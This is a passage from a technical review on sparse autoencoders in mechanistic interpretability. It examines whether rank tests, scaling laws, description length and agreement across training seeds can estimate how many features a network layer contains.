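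Bi-cross-validation can also select too many latents, because unnecessary ones may not harm the predictions. Neuroscientists use a similar test, co-smoothing, in which they infer hidden variables from some neurons and predict the activity of others. In *When predict can also explain*, Dabholkar and Barak (2024) checked co-smoothing by training 400 models, with between 4 and 15 states, on simulated data from a four-state model. All predicted well, and the larger ones tended to do slightly better. Some had several states for the same true state, which didn't affect the predictions. An SAE with several latents for one feature could pass bi-cross-validation in the same way.

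The remedy is to refit the final prediction step with very little data. A model with duplicate states must divide the same few examples among more states, so its estimates are noisier. In a simple two-state case, the duplicate states doubled the expected loss from estimation error. Among the simulated models that predicted well, scores based on only six trials closely tracked how much unnecessary structure a model contained. For SAEs, this would mean fitting the decoder for the hidden coordinates on a small number of tokens, because the penalty for duplicates shrinks as the data grow.

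Finally, the test depends on the choice of coordinates. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, derived the reason for a network with one linear hidden unit. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and r a direction of length 1. Ordinary reconstruction rewards the direction in proportion to rᵀΣr, its total variance. Predicting hidden coordinates rewards it in proportion to

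rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

where diag Σ contains only the variances of the individual coordinates. A coordinate's own variance earns nothing, since a hidden coordinate can't help to predict itself. A rotation changes which part of Σ lies on the diagonal, so bi-cross-validation keeps one component or none in the two-coordinate example from parallel analysis, depending on the axes.

Owen and Perry suggest randomly rotating the data if a researcher is worried about missing components that affect only a few rows or columns. But, as with parallel analysis, a rotation can make uneven noise look like real components. Medina Moreira and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of uneven noise, hiding coordinates lets a linear network find a shared direction that PCA misses no matter how many samples there are per coordinate. Rotating first could remove that advantage. The original axes are therefore better for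 a layer of neurons with uneven noise, while a rotation makes more sense in the residual stream.

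## Why rank tests cannot set the width of an overcomplete dictionary

Rank tests estimate how many directions stand out from noise, so for a layer with 768 coordinates they can never return more than 768. They therefore cannot help choose between 16,384 and 65,536 latents. Removing this limit would not solve the problem, because the tests rely on the covariance matrix, and very different numbers of features can produce the same covariance matrix.

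### Different features, same covariance

Suppose each activation is a sum of feature directions g₁, g₂, …, each multiplied by an independent coefficient. A feature with direction g and coefficient variance s² adds s²ggᵀ to the covariance matrix.

Take two perpendicular features in a plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose coefficients have variance 1. Their covariance matrix is the identity:

[[1, 0], [0, 1]]

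Now take three features 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), whose coefficients have variance 2/3. Their contributions add up to

(2/3) × ([[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[1/4, −√3/4], [−√3/4, 3/4]] + [[1/4, √3/4], [√3/4, 3/4]]) = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

The two matrices are identical. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for any number q of evenly spaced lines in a plane, which gives the identity matrix if each coefficient has variance 2/q. If the plane lies in a 768-dimensional layer with a little noise, a good rank test returns two every time, which is the correct dimension whether the plane contains two features or two hundred.

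The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Let C be any d × d covariance matrix and m any number from d upwards. There are always m unit vectors u₁ to uₘ whose products uuᵀ add up to (m/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. (Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame, and the three vectors above are an example.) Give each feature the direction C^(1/2)u and a coefficient of variance d/m. The covariance matrix is then

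C^(1/2) × (d/m)(m/d)I × C^(1/2) = C

Any covariance matrix measured in Pythia-160M could therefore come from 768, 16,384 or a million features. The features can also be arbitrarily rare, since a rare coefficient can have any variance if it is large enough when present.

This limitation applies directly to scree plots, the Kaiser rule, variance cut-offs and Marchenko-Pastur thresholds. With many tokens, it also applies to parallel analysis, because its thresholds then depend only on the column variances, and to bi-cross-validation with PCA-style components, because its predictions depend only on covariances.

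### What higher-order statistics add

If only one feature is active at a time, the points in the first example lie along two lines and those in the second along three, so a scatter plot would show the number of features. The covariance matrix doesn't capture this pattern, but higher-order statistics capture some of it.

The fourth cumulant is a useful example. It is zero for a normal distribution and large for a quantity that is usually zero but occasionally large. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give a general formula for the cumulants of such mixtures. Along a direction t, the fourth cumulant of the activations is the sum over features of

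λ(g·t)⁴

where λ is the fourth cumulant of the feature's coefficient. The variance has the same form, with squares instead of fourth powers.

Let a be the fourth cumulant of each coefficient after rescaling it to variance 1. With the two perpendicular features, the fourth cumulant of the data equals a along either feature and a/2 halfway between them. With the three features, it equals a/2 in every direction, so it separates the two cases. But six features along evenly spaced lines also give a/2 in every direction if their coefficients have a fourth cumulant of 2a. Rarer features have larger fourth cumulants, so this statistic can't distinguish three features from six that each appear about half as often. Distinguishing them would require higher-order cumulants or some knowledge of how rare the features are.

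In principle, the full distribution can determine all the directions, apart from their order and scale. Wang and Seigal cite an earlier theorem that it does so if the coefficients are independent, none is normally distributed and no two directions lie on the same line. They also allow one normally distributed coefficient, in which case almost any set of up to d(d − 1)/2 directions in d coordinates is still identifiable. For 768 coordinates, that is up to 294,528 directions.

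But the amount of data needed can be enormous. Xiao and colleagues consider ten evenly spaced features in a plane, all active at once, and suppose the researcher knows everything except the arrangement's rotation. Finding the rotation to within 4.5 degrees, with a 75% chance of success, takes at least about 60 million observations. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of features. Assuming independence is also unrealistic for language, where features for French text and French accents would often appear together.

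### What sparsity adds

Sparse dictionary learning replaces independence with the assumption that at most k features are active in any token. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, giving red, green and blue three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Dark red, with strengths (1/3, 0, 0), lands on the same point as salmon, with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two colours can be active, salmon is ruled out because it uses all three, and the point has only one code.

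An activation has at most one code with k active features if every set of 2k directions in the dictionary is linearly independent. Almost every dictionary meets this requirement, called the spark condition, when 2k is at most d. Without noise, a code with 80 active features in 768 coordinates is therefore unique for almost every dictionary.

The spark condition also helps to identify the dictionary itself. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, given enough varied data, any dictionary that has the same size as the original and reproduces the data with k active features must match the original, apart from order and scale. One version of their theorem requires k + 1 examples of every combination of k features. For 16,384 features with 80 active, that is about 10^220 tokens. Fewer might be enough, but a real training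 run has far too few for the theorem to apply.

Hillar and Sommer assume that the researcher knows the dictionary's size. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) drop that assumption and allow some noise. They prove that, under similar conditions, no dictionary smaller than the true one can reproduce the data closely with only k active features. The number of features can therefore be defined as the size of the smallest dictionary that closely reproduces the data at a given sparsity.

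How many latents a dictionary needs depends on k, the number that can be active at once. It needs 768 if all of them can be active, but one for every distinct direction in the data if only one can. Garfinkle and Hillar also need an upper limit on dictionary size to exclude the trivial dictionary with one entry per token.

The theorem also gives a partial guarantee when the dictionary is too large. Suppose there are 10,000 features in a 100 × 100 grid, and the features in any row or column can be active together. Each feature then belongs to two combinations, its row and its column. A dictionary of 12,000 is guaranteed to contain at least 8,000 of the true features, but at 20,000 the guarantee disappears. If it takes 100 combinations to single out each feature instead of two, the guarantee disappears once the dictionary is just over 1% too large. Larger dictionaries may still contain the true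 features, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably tell apart two features that always appear together. This is true whatever the dictionary's size.

### When training finds the true features

Identifiability means that the data determine the answer, but SAE training may still fail to find it. The theorems on training need strong assumptions of their own.

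*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. It proves that the true features minimise the reconstruction loss if they are so sparse that almost every token has at most one, and if no two feature directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The solution is unique if the width also equals the true number of features. At most 2d directions in a d-dimensional space can meet the angle condition. For 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536, so the theorem can't apply to a layer with 16,384 features.

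When features are less sparse, even the correct dictionary can give wrong codes. Cui and colleagues consider the case where the three features 120 degrees apart are active together, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the features even though each has its own latent.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) shows that a dictionary can reach almost zero reconstruction loss without recovering any true feature. When the width exceeds the number of features, the equations for zero loss have many solutions. Training can also get stuck before reaching any of them. In an example with two features and two latents, the gradient is zero at a point where one latent responds to both features and the other is dead. Counting live latents at that point would give one feature instead of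 two.

The most positive result comes from Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They adjust each latent's bias to control how often it activates, and proved that a simplified version of this method recovers every feature. The main assumptions are:

- The feature directions are random.
- Each token contains only a few features.
- All features are about equally common, and each is strong enough in a reasonable share of the tokens that contain it.
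- Features don't appear together too often.
- The SAE is much wider than the number of features.

The formula for the last condition requires at least roughly n^1.5 latents for n features, or about 2 million for 16,384 features. Far fewer were enough in the simulations, where latents could respond to what other latents had already learned. The theorem guarantees a latent for every feature, but some latents may match no feature, so in either case the width that makes training succeed is not an estimate of n.

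*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two trained SAEs with each other. Under certain conditions, if both reconstruct the data closely, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly identical. A researcher can at least measure this agreement in a real model, unlike agreement with the true features.

### What "how many features?" can mean

People who ask how many features a layer has may have different quantities in mind. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that papers call capacity. The first three questions below are about the most relevant of these, and the fourth is about dictionary width.

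| Question | What limits the answer |
|---|---|
| How many features can a layer represent with nearly perpendicular directions? | The number can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates |
| How many active features can a decoder read at once? | The coordinates needed grow roughly with k² for a single linear map, but with k for sparse optimization |
| How many new features can a layer compute? | About d²/log d for certain families of logical tasks |
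| How many latents does the dictionary have? | The researcher's choice and compute budget |

The first number makes very wide dictionaries seem natural, but even when features have separate directions, a decoder may not be able to recover them from the sum of those directions. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the number of coordinates needed to decode them with a linear map and roughly doubles the number needed with sparse optimization.

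The third number is much smaller than the first. A new feature might be, for example, one that is present only when two existing features are both present. Shi and colleagues take the limit of d²/log d from work by Adler and Shavit. It applies to a network design of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any task in the family, so a network that computes one particular set of features may need fewer coordinates. All three numbers are limits on what a layer could do, so they can't be used to determine how many features a trained layer has.

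### There may be no single number

All these theorems assume that a list of true features exists. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) drops this assumption and studies which dictionaries are optimal for arbitrary data. As the dictionary widens, its categories become finer, until every ray of data (all activations that point in the same direction) has its own latent. The analysis of this limit uses dictionaries far wider than any real one, with up to about n²/2 latents for n data points. Still, it shows that the objective can keep rewarding finer categories even if the network has no matching list of features.

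Experiments on real SAEs support this. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of a first and found that the first SAE's latents often split into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, so its latents were not all indivisible.

Some concepts may not consist of separate directions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and others in which language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. A dictionary can cover the circle with seven latents or seventy, and more latents approximate it more finely. The circle could also come from several correlated one-dimensional features, so this example doesn't settle whether some concepts lack separate directions.

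If a network has no single correct number of components, a researcher can still choose a dictionary width to suit the task, as Leask and colleagues advise, but could not defend that width as an estimate of a property of the network.

### Where rank tests are still the right tool

A rank test can still distinguish two possible arrangements of the days of the week, even though an SAE might use seven latents for both. If the average activations for the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, their covariance matrix has two equal nonzero eigenvalues. If the averages are instead perpendicular vectors of equal length, the matrix has six, because subtracting the mean removes one dimension. To set the threshold for counting an eigenvalue as nonzero, a researcher can shuffle the day labels among the individual activations, recompute the averages and see how large the eigenvalues become by chance.

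Rank tests are also useful for small sets of contrast vectors, such as the 200 for honesty in the earlier example. The researcher wants to know whether the vectors share one direction, several or none, which is a question about dimensions.

Rank tests can also measure the dimension of a group of related latents. Suppose 20 latents all respond to dates. If their directions were random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the squared singular values of the 20 × 768 matrix of directions would lie between about 0.70 and 1.35. If three values are far above 1.35 and the rest are close to zero, the directions lie mostly in a three-dimensional subspace, and the 20 latents may be representing parts of one object. The subspace may be more reliable than the latents, which can change between training runs while the subspace stays the same.

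Random vectors are a lenient comparison because the latents in a dictionary tend to point in directions where the activations vary most. Random groups of 20 latents from the same dictionary give a fairer threshold. If the researcher chose the 20 latents being tested because their directions were similar, the comparison groups must be chosen the same way, or almost any cluster will seem low-dimensional.

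## Scaling laws and description length

Researchers cannot use the covariance matrix to set the width of an overcomplete dictionary, so some choose the width that minimizes another measurable quantity. They have tried minimizing the reconstruction error achievable with a given amount of compute, and the number of bits needed to describe the activations.

### How error falls with width

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped improving, then fitted a formula to the results. For width m and k active latents per token, the unexplained share of the variance is

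L(m, k) = A m^(−a) + c

where all three coefficients depend on k:

A = 0.61 k^0.26

a = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

c = 0.27 k^(−0.085)

The first term is a power law, and c is the error that would remain at any width. The formula gives these values:

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 65,536 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited (c) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The exponent a rises with k, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. The fit holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of coordinates.

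Under a power law, the error approaches the constant c smoothly, with no elbow to mark a natural place to stop. At k = 32, coming within 10% of c would take about 340 billion latents. The value of c is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate law for error against compute, and its constant is 0.09, while the formula above gives 0.16 even at k = 512. They had not expected to need a constant, and suggested that it might reflect unstructured noise in the activations.

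### What a compute budget decides

If C is the compute spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's own training compute, the lowest error they could reach was about

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

Halving the part above the constant takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

The best dictionary width depends on the compute budget. The compute per token is roughly proportional to the width m, so a budget fixes the product of width and training tokens. Within that budget, a wider dictionary has more latents but gets fewer training tokens. Suppose the error above the constant is m^(−1/4) + T^(−1/4) for T tokens, in units where mT = C. The best width is then √C, so a budget 100 times larger makes the best width ten times larger, even though the network and its features are the same. The compute-optimal width is therefore not an estimate of the number of features.

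The compute budget still affects the choice of dictionary size when every dictionary is trained to convergence. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as m^0.65, where m is the dictionary width. Compute therefore grew roughly as m^1.65, so ten times the compute allows a dictionary about four times as wide. This trend can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually have almost no tokens to learn from.

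Gao and colleagues call the compute-optimal approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Unlike a language model's users, who want its predictions, interpretability researchers want an autoencoder's latents. A wider dictionary can reach a lower error without having better latents, as in the earlier pure-noise example. Gao and colleagues' other measures also gave no clear point at which to stop widening the dictionary. For example, wider dictionaries were generally better at matching 61 sets of human labels.

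They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error at k = 32. This may be because larger models have more features, but 32 is also smaller relative to a larger model's number of coordinates, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Tiling a curved feature

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether error could keep falling while a growing dictionary found few new features. Their model treats training as an allocation problem. Feature i appears in a share pᵢ of the tokens, and mᵢ latents represent it, leaving a loss of Lᵢ(mᵢ) when it appears. The best dictionary minimizes

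p₁L₁(m₁) + p₂L₂(m₂) + …

with m₁ + m₂ + … = m.

If every feature is either on or off, each needs only one latent. The best dictionary of width m then represents the m most common features, so its width equals the number of features found. If the feature of rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss that more latents could remove falls as m^(−α).

A feature manifold is a feature that varies along a curve or surface, such as a circle in a plane. Suppose an SAE reconstructs points on a circle of radius 1 and pays a penalty on the sum of the code's entries. With 4 evenly spaced latents, a point halfway between two neighbours needs entries that add up to 1.41. With 8 latents the sum is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Each increase lowers the loss, even though the SAE is still representing the same circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling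 until there were dozens of latents.

They then supposed that the loss on every feature falls as mᵢ^(−β). The outcome depends on which exponent is smaller:

| Case | Total loss falls as | Number of features found grows as |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | m^(−α) | m |
| β < α | m^(−β) | m^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

In the second case, the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a much smaller β and made all the others on-or-off features. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

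A short calculation gives a similar number. At the best allocation, the last latent added to the manifold saves as much loss as the last new feature, so if D is the number of features found,

βm₁^(−β−1) = D^(−1.5)

With β = 0.05 and nearly all of the 100 million latents on the manifold, D is about 2.9 million.

The loss follows a power law whether the added latents represent rarer features or tile common ones more finely, so a scaling curve can't distinguish the two. The exponent of 0.16 in Gao and colleagues' fit at k = 32 could come from either.

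### Do real dictionaries tile?

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows α or β for a real network. On hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, and a sphere could occupy at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength varied, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider this the best argument that manifolds may not cause problems in practice.

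Their estimate of α is weaker. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the latents' frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they estimated α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, and α must be positive in their model. The latents' frequencies also may not match those of the features.

They also looked for latents with nearly identical directions, which fine tiling should produce. They found few in Gemma Scope and more in an image classifier, but those in the classifier could be duplicates.

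In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for tiling directly in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations for concepts with a natural order or cycle, such as years, temperatures and days of the week, and trained five types of SAE with 8 or 16 times as many latents as coordinates. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. A dictionary that captured a curve compactly would need only as many latents as the dimension of the subspace containing the curve, but on average reconstruction kept improving well past that number. Among the latents for years, some responded to a final digit and others to a decade.

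Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that many overlapping latents share a curve and no small group accounts for it. So real SAEs use more latents on manifolds than the manifolds' dimensions require. It is still unknown how much of the whole dictionary goes to manifolds, and whether that share grows with width, as the allocation model requires. Their results also weaken the evidence from similar directions. In a small test with three latents for each of three concepts, grouping the latents by the similarity of their directions did not recover the concepts, but grouping them by statistics on which latents fire together did.

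Curvature might also explain part of the constant in the scaling law. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries across all 68 layers of two models. In the larger model, a measure of the activations' curvature explained 93% of the variation in the width exponent across layers. A width chosen from one layer's scaling law may therefore be a poor choice for another layer.

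Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real layers, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. For manifolds of at least seven dimensions, dimension mainly determined how quickly error fell with width, and curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest width, 4,096. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. So some error can remain because an SAE approximates curves with a few straight directions, even if no feature is missing. The evidence from real models is more limited, because most layers had only two widths and only six had enough widths to estimate a constant.

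### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle prefers the explanation that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the dictionary. To send one token's activation, the sender lists its active latents. Identifying one latent out of m takes log₂ m bits, and sending its value to a chosen precision takes B bits. With L0 active latents, the total is

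L0 × (B + log₂ m)

Width now adds to the description length, but only slightly. In the running example, with 16,384 latents, 80 active and B = 7, a token takes 80 × 21 = 1,680 bits. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent. The wider dictionary gives a shorter description if it reaches the same error with 76 active latents instead of 80.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared a published SAE for GPT-2 small with two extremes:

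| Description | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token input | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 for the last row, which is the product of 7 and 1,999 when it should be their sum. After the correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin.

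Most of the gap between the SAE's 1,405 bits and the 5,376 bits for raw activations comes from the tolerated error, so the gap is not evidence that the latents are real features. The SAE loses 7% of the variance, while the raw description loses only rounding error. At the same 7% error, an ideal code without a dictionary would need at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits. It would need fewer if a few directions held most of the variance, as they do in Pythia-160M, though better coding would shorten the SAE's description too.

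Ayonrinde and colleagues also used description length to choose between dictionaries. They trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and kept those with a squared error of about 0.015. Then they reduced the precision of the codes as far as the error allowed, to roughly 5 bits per value, and computed the description lengths. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones with few active latents learned whole digits that resembled training images. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes.

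This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to describe digits. But the SAEs decomposed the images instead of a network's activations, so the experiment can't show that the shortest description matches what a network has learned.

### What the count assumes

The formula above is only an upper bound. It includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the latents, although the order carries no information. Removing those bits saves about 395 of the 1,680 in the running example. The sender can save more by giving common latents shorter labels. Ayonrinde and colleagues' full procedure does this by using each latent's own distribution of values, but it still treats the latents as independent.

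The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues include these in their definition but set them aside because the dictionary's size stays fixed as the number of tokens grows. That size does depend on width, though. At 8 bits per number, a dictionary for Pythia-160M takes 101 million bits with 16,384 latents and 403 million with 65,536. Over 500 million tokens, that is 0.2 and 0.8 bits per token, which hardly matters. Over one million tokens, it is 101 and 403 bits per token, which could easily change the choice of width, so the best width depends on how much text the researcher wants to describe.

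*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the training loss, with one term for the codes and another for each component that is used at all. The paper interprets these terms as code lengths, but the researcher still has to set the weight on the code term.

Even with a large amount of data, description length may not have a minimum at any practical width. Gao and colleagues' formula gives the number of active latents needed to reach a chosen error on GPT-4. The table uses an error of 0.40 and B = 7, and leaves out the dictionary's cost:

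| Width | Active latents needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 224 | 4,704 |
| 32,768 | 111 | 2,442 |
| 65,536 | 65 | 1,495 |
| 131,072 | 43 | 1,032 |

Each doubling of the dictionary's width shortens the description considerably, so the rule selects the widest dictionary in this range. If GPT-4 has a minimum like the one on MNIST, it must lie at a larger width.

The principle also doesn't determine how much error to tolerate. If the tolerance is set below c, no dictionary can meet it, whatever its width. One way to set the tolerance is to measure how much error a task can bear. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structuring Sparsity* by gradually degrading the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and measuring its performance. Classification and segmentation barely suffered until 20% of the variance was gone, but depth estimation could lose only about 10%. The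 acceptable error, and perhaps the best width, can therefore differ between tasks for the same network.

### Blocks of latents

Fel and colleagues used description length to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries made of blocks. A block is a group of b directions that are active or inactive together, so one block can represent a whole curve. Their total adds the lengths needed to describe which blocks are active, the values inside them, the remaining error, and the dictionary, with the dictionary's length divided by the number of tokens.

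Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to identify the active ones. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same 48 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 449 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error, but they require more values per block.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries of three types on DINOv3, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks and block sizes from 1 to 32. For the type whose directions are perpendicular within each block, blocks of 2 to 4 directions gave the shortest descriptions. For a type without that constraint, the best size was 1 to 3, so an ordinary SAE, which has a block size of 1, was sometimes as good as any block design. Description length changed little near the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues are more confident in the general advantage of moderate blocks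 than in any particular size. Consistent with that advantage, a separate measurement found that blocks with room for 16 dimensions typically used about three.

Blocks also change what a researcher counts. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, a single block responded to curves at every angle, whereas many SAE latents each responded to curves at different angles.

### Is the shortest description the faithful one?

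Ayonrinde and colleagues give an example in which the shortest description can have too many latents. Their example network has two on-or-off features, each present in 10% of tokens. An SAE could use one latent for each feature, or three latents for "first only", "second only" and "both". If the features are independent, two latents need 0.938 bits per token and three need 0.954, so the shorter description has the right number of latents. But if the features appear together in 8% of tokens, three latents need only 0.685 bits per token, while two still need 0.938.

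The preference for three latents comes from treating them as independent. If the sender transmits the first feature and then the second given the first, the two-latent dictionary needs only 0.680 bits. The three-latent dictionary also needs 0.680 bits under the same kind of code, so the two tie. The choice of width can therefore depend on the coding scheme, even when the network and data are the same.

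The shortest description is the right one under certain conditions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations are exact sums of at most K out of M features, that every combination of K features occurs with enough variety, and that a dictionary's codes can be recovered reliably from the activations. They prove that no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K latents for every input, and that any dictionary with fewer than M latents must sometimes use at least 2K.

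Their theorem doesn't mention bits, but it has a simple consequence for the formula above if L0 means the largest number of active latents. A smaller dictionary has to send at least twice as many latents, so its description is shorter only if

2(B + log₂ m) < B + log₂ M

With B = 7 and M = 16,384, m would have to be 11 or less, which is too few latents to reproduce a 768-dimensional layer. A larger dictionary needs more bits per latent and can't use fewer latents, so the true dictionary has the shortest description.

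Like Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this one has conditions that real text doesn't meet, because the text contains too few combinations of features, and real SAEs leave some error. It also doesn't cover the three-latent dictionary in the example, whose codes are ambiguous because the third direction is the sum of the other two. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out this kind of splitting.

Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate the activations. It guarantees that these dictionaries recover the most common features if k is right, but the guarantee is weak. With the feature frequencies from Michaud and colleagues' simulation, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the cube root of the width. Dictionaries in Peng and colleagues' own simulations recovered far more.

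Like reconstruction error, description length measures the activations and not their effect on the network's output. Ayonrinde and colleagues' definition partly fixes this weakness, because researchers can set the tolerated error by how much the language model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

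## Agreement across random seeds and dictionary sizes

Reconstruction error and description length measure how well a dictionary describes the activations, but dictionaries with quite different latents can score equally well. Another test is to train SAEs from different seeds, which set the random starting values, and compare their latents. If the network has a definite list of features and a dictionary has recovered them, training from another seed should recover the same list. A dictionary of the wrong size can fail in many ways, so its latents should change from run to run.

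### Three estimators from 2022

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey and others at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used this idea to look for the right width. They generated artificial activations from known feature directions, with twice as many directions as coordinates. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together.

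They scored each dictionary by its mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) with the true features. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For n true features gᵢ and dictionary rows dⱼ,

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

The score is the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. With a suitable sparsity penalty, dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as true features recovered almost all of those features.

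Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team proposed three signs of a good width that don't require them:

- **Dead latents.** Almost no latents died on the artificial data until the dictionary was larger than the number of features or the penalty was too strong.
- **Flat regions of the loss.** As the penalty grew stronger, both parts of the loss stayed nearly constant over the range where recovery was good. Dictionaries that were too small had no such range.
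- **Agreement with larger dictionaries.** Here the latents of the smaller dictionary take the place of the true features in the MMCS. If the smaller dictionary is too small, it contains blends that the larger one lacks. If it is too large, its surplus latents match nothing. Agreement should therefore peak at the right width.

On the artificial data, the number of dead latents and the agreement between dictionaries both indicated roughly the right settings. The flat regions helped with choosing the penalty but were harder to use for choosing the dictionary size.

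None of the three gave a clear answer on a small language model with 256 coordinates. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, the loss had no obvious peaks, and dictionaries of different sizes often had quite different latents. The team took the absence of dead latents as what they called very weak, tentative evidence of more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per coordinate.

In a later retrospective, Sharkey regretted publishing that number because many people read too much into it despite the warnings. Sharkey also strongly suspected that the SAEs had been trained too briefly, and pointed out that the loss mistakenly divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, so a dictionary ten times as wide had a tenth of the penalty at the same setting. This may have kept some latents alive in the widest dictionaries, although the team also tried stronger settings.

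### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs of the same width on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents one-to-one so that total similarity was as high as possible. They matched encoder and decoder vectors separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

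SAEs trained with different random seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell which passages activated it with 86.5% accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was almost perpendicular to it. A single training run can therefore miss patterns that another run finds.

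The results depend little on the matching method. In Paulo and Belrose's 2025 preprint, MMCS was only slightly higher than the average similarity of one-to-one pairs, and both changed in the same way with width, L0 and training time.

Agreement scores based on best matches should be compared with chance, because the best match among thousands of directions can look good by accident. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of only about 0.14, so 0.7 is a safe threshold. Chance matters more in layers with fewer dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports a mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) of 0.73 for a transformer with 128 dimensions. This is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, so the chance level was about 0.30.

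Liu also found that reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, while agreement kept rising for more than 1,000. In some experiments in *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of chance when reconstruction seemed to have converged. Low agreement can therefore result from stopping training too early.

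### How often each latent returns

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a billion training tokens. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

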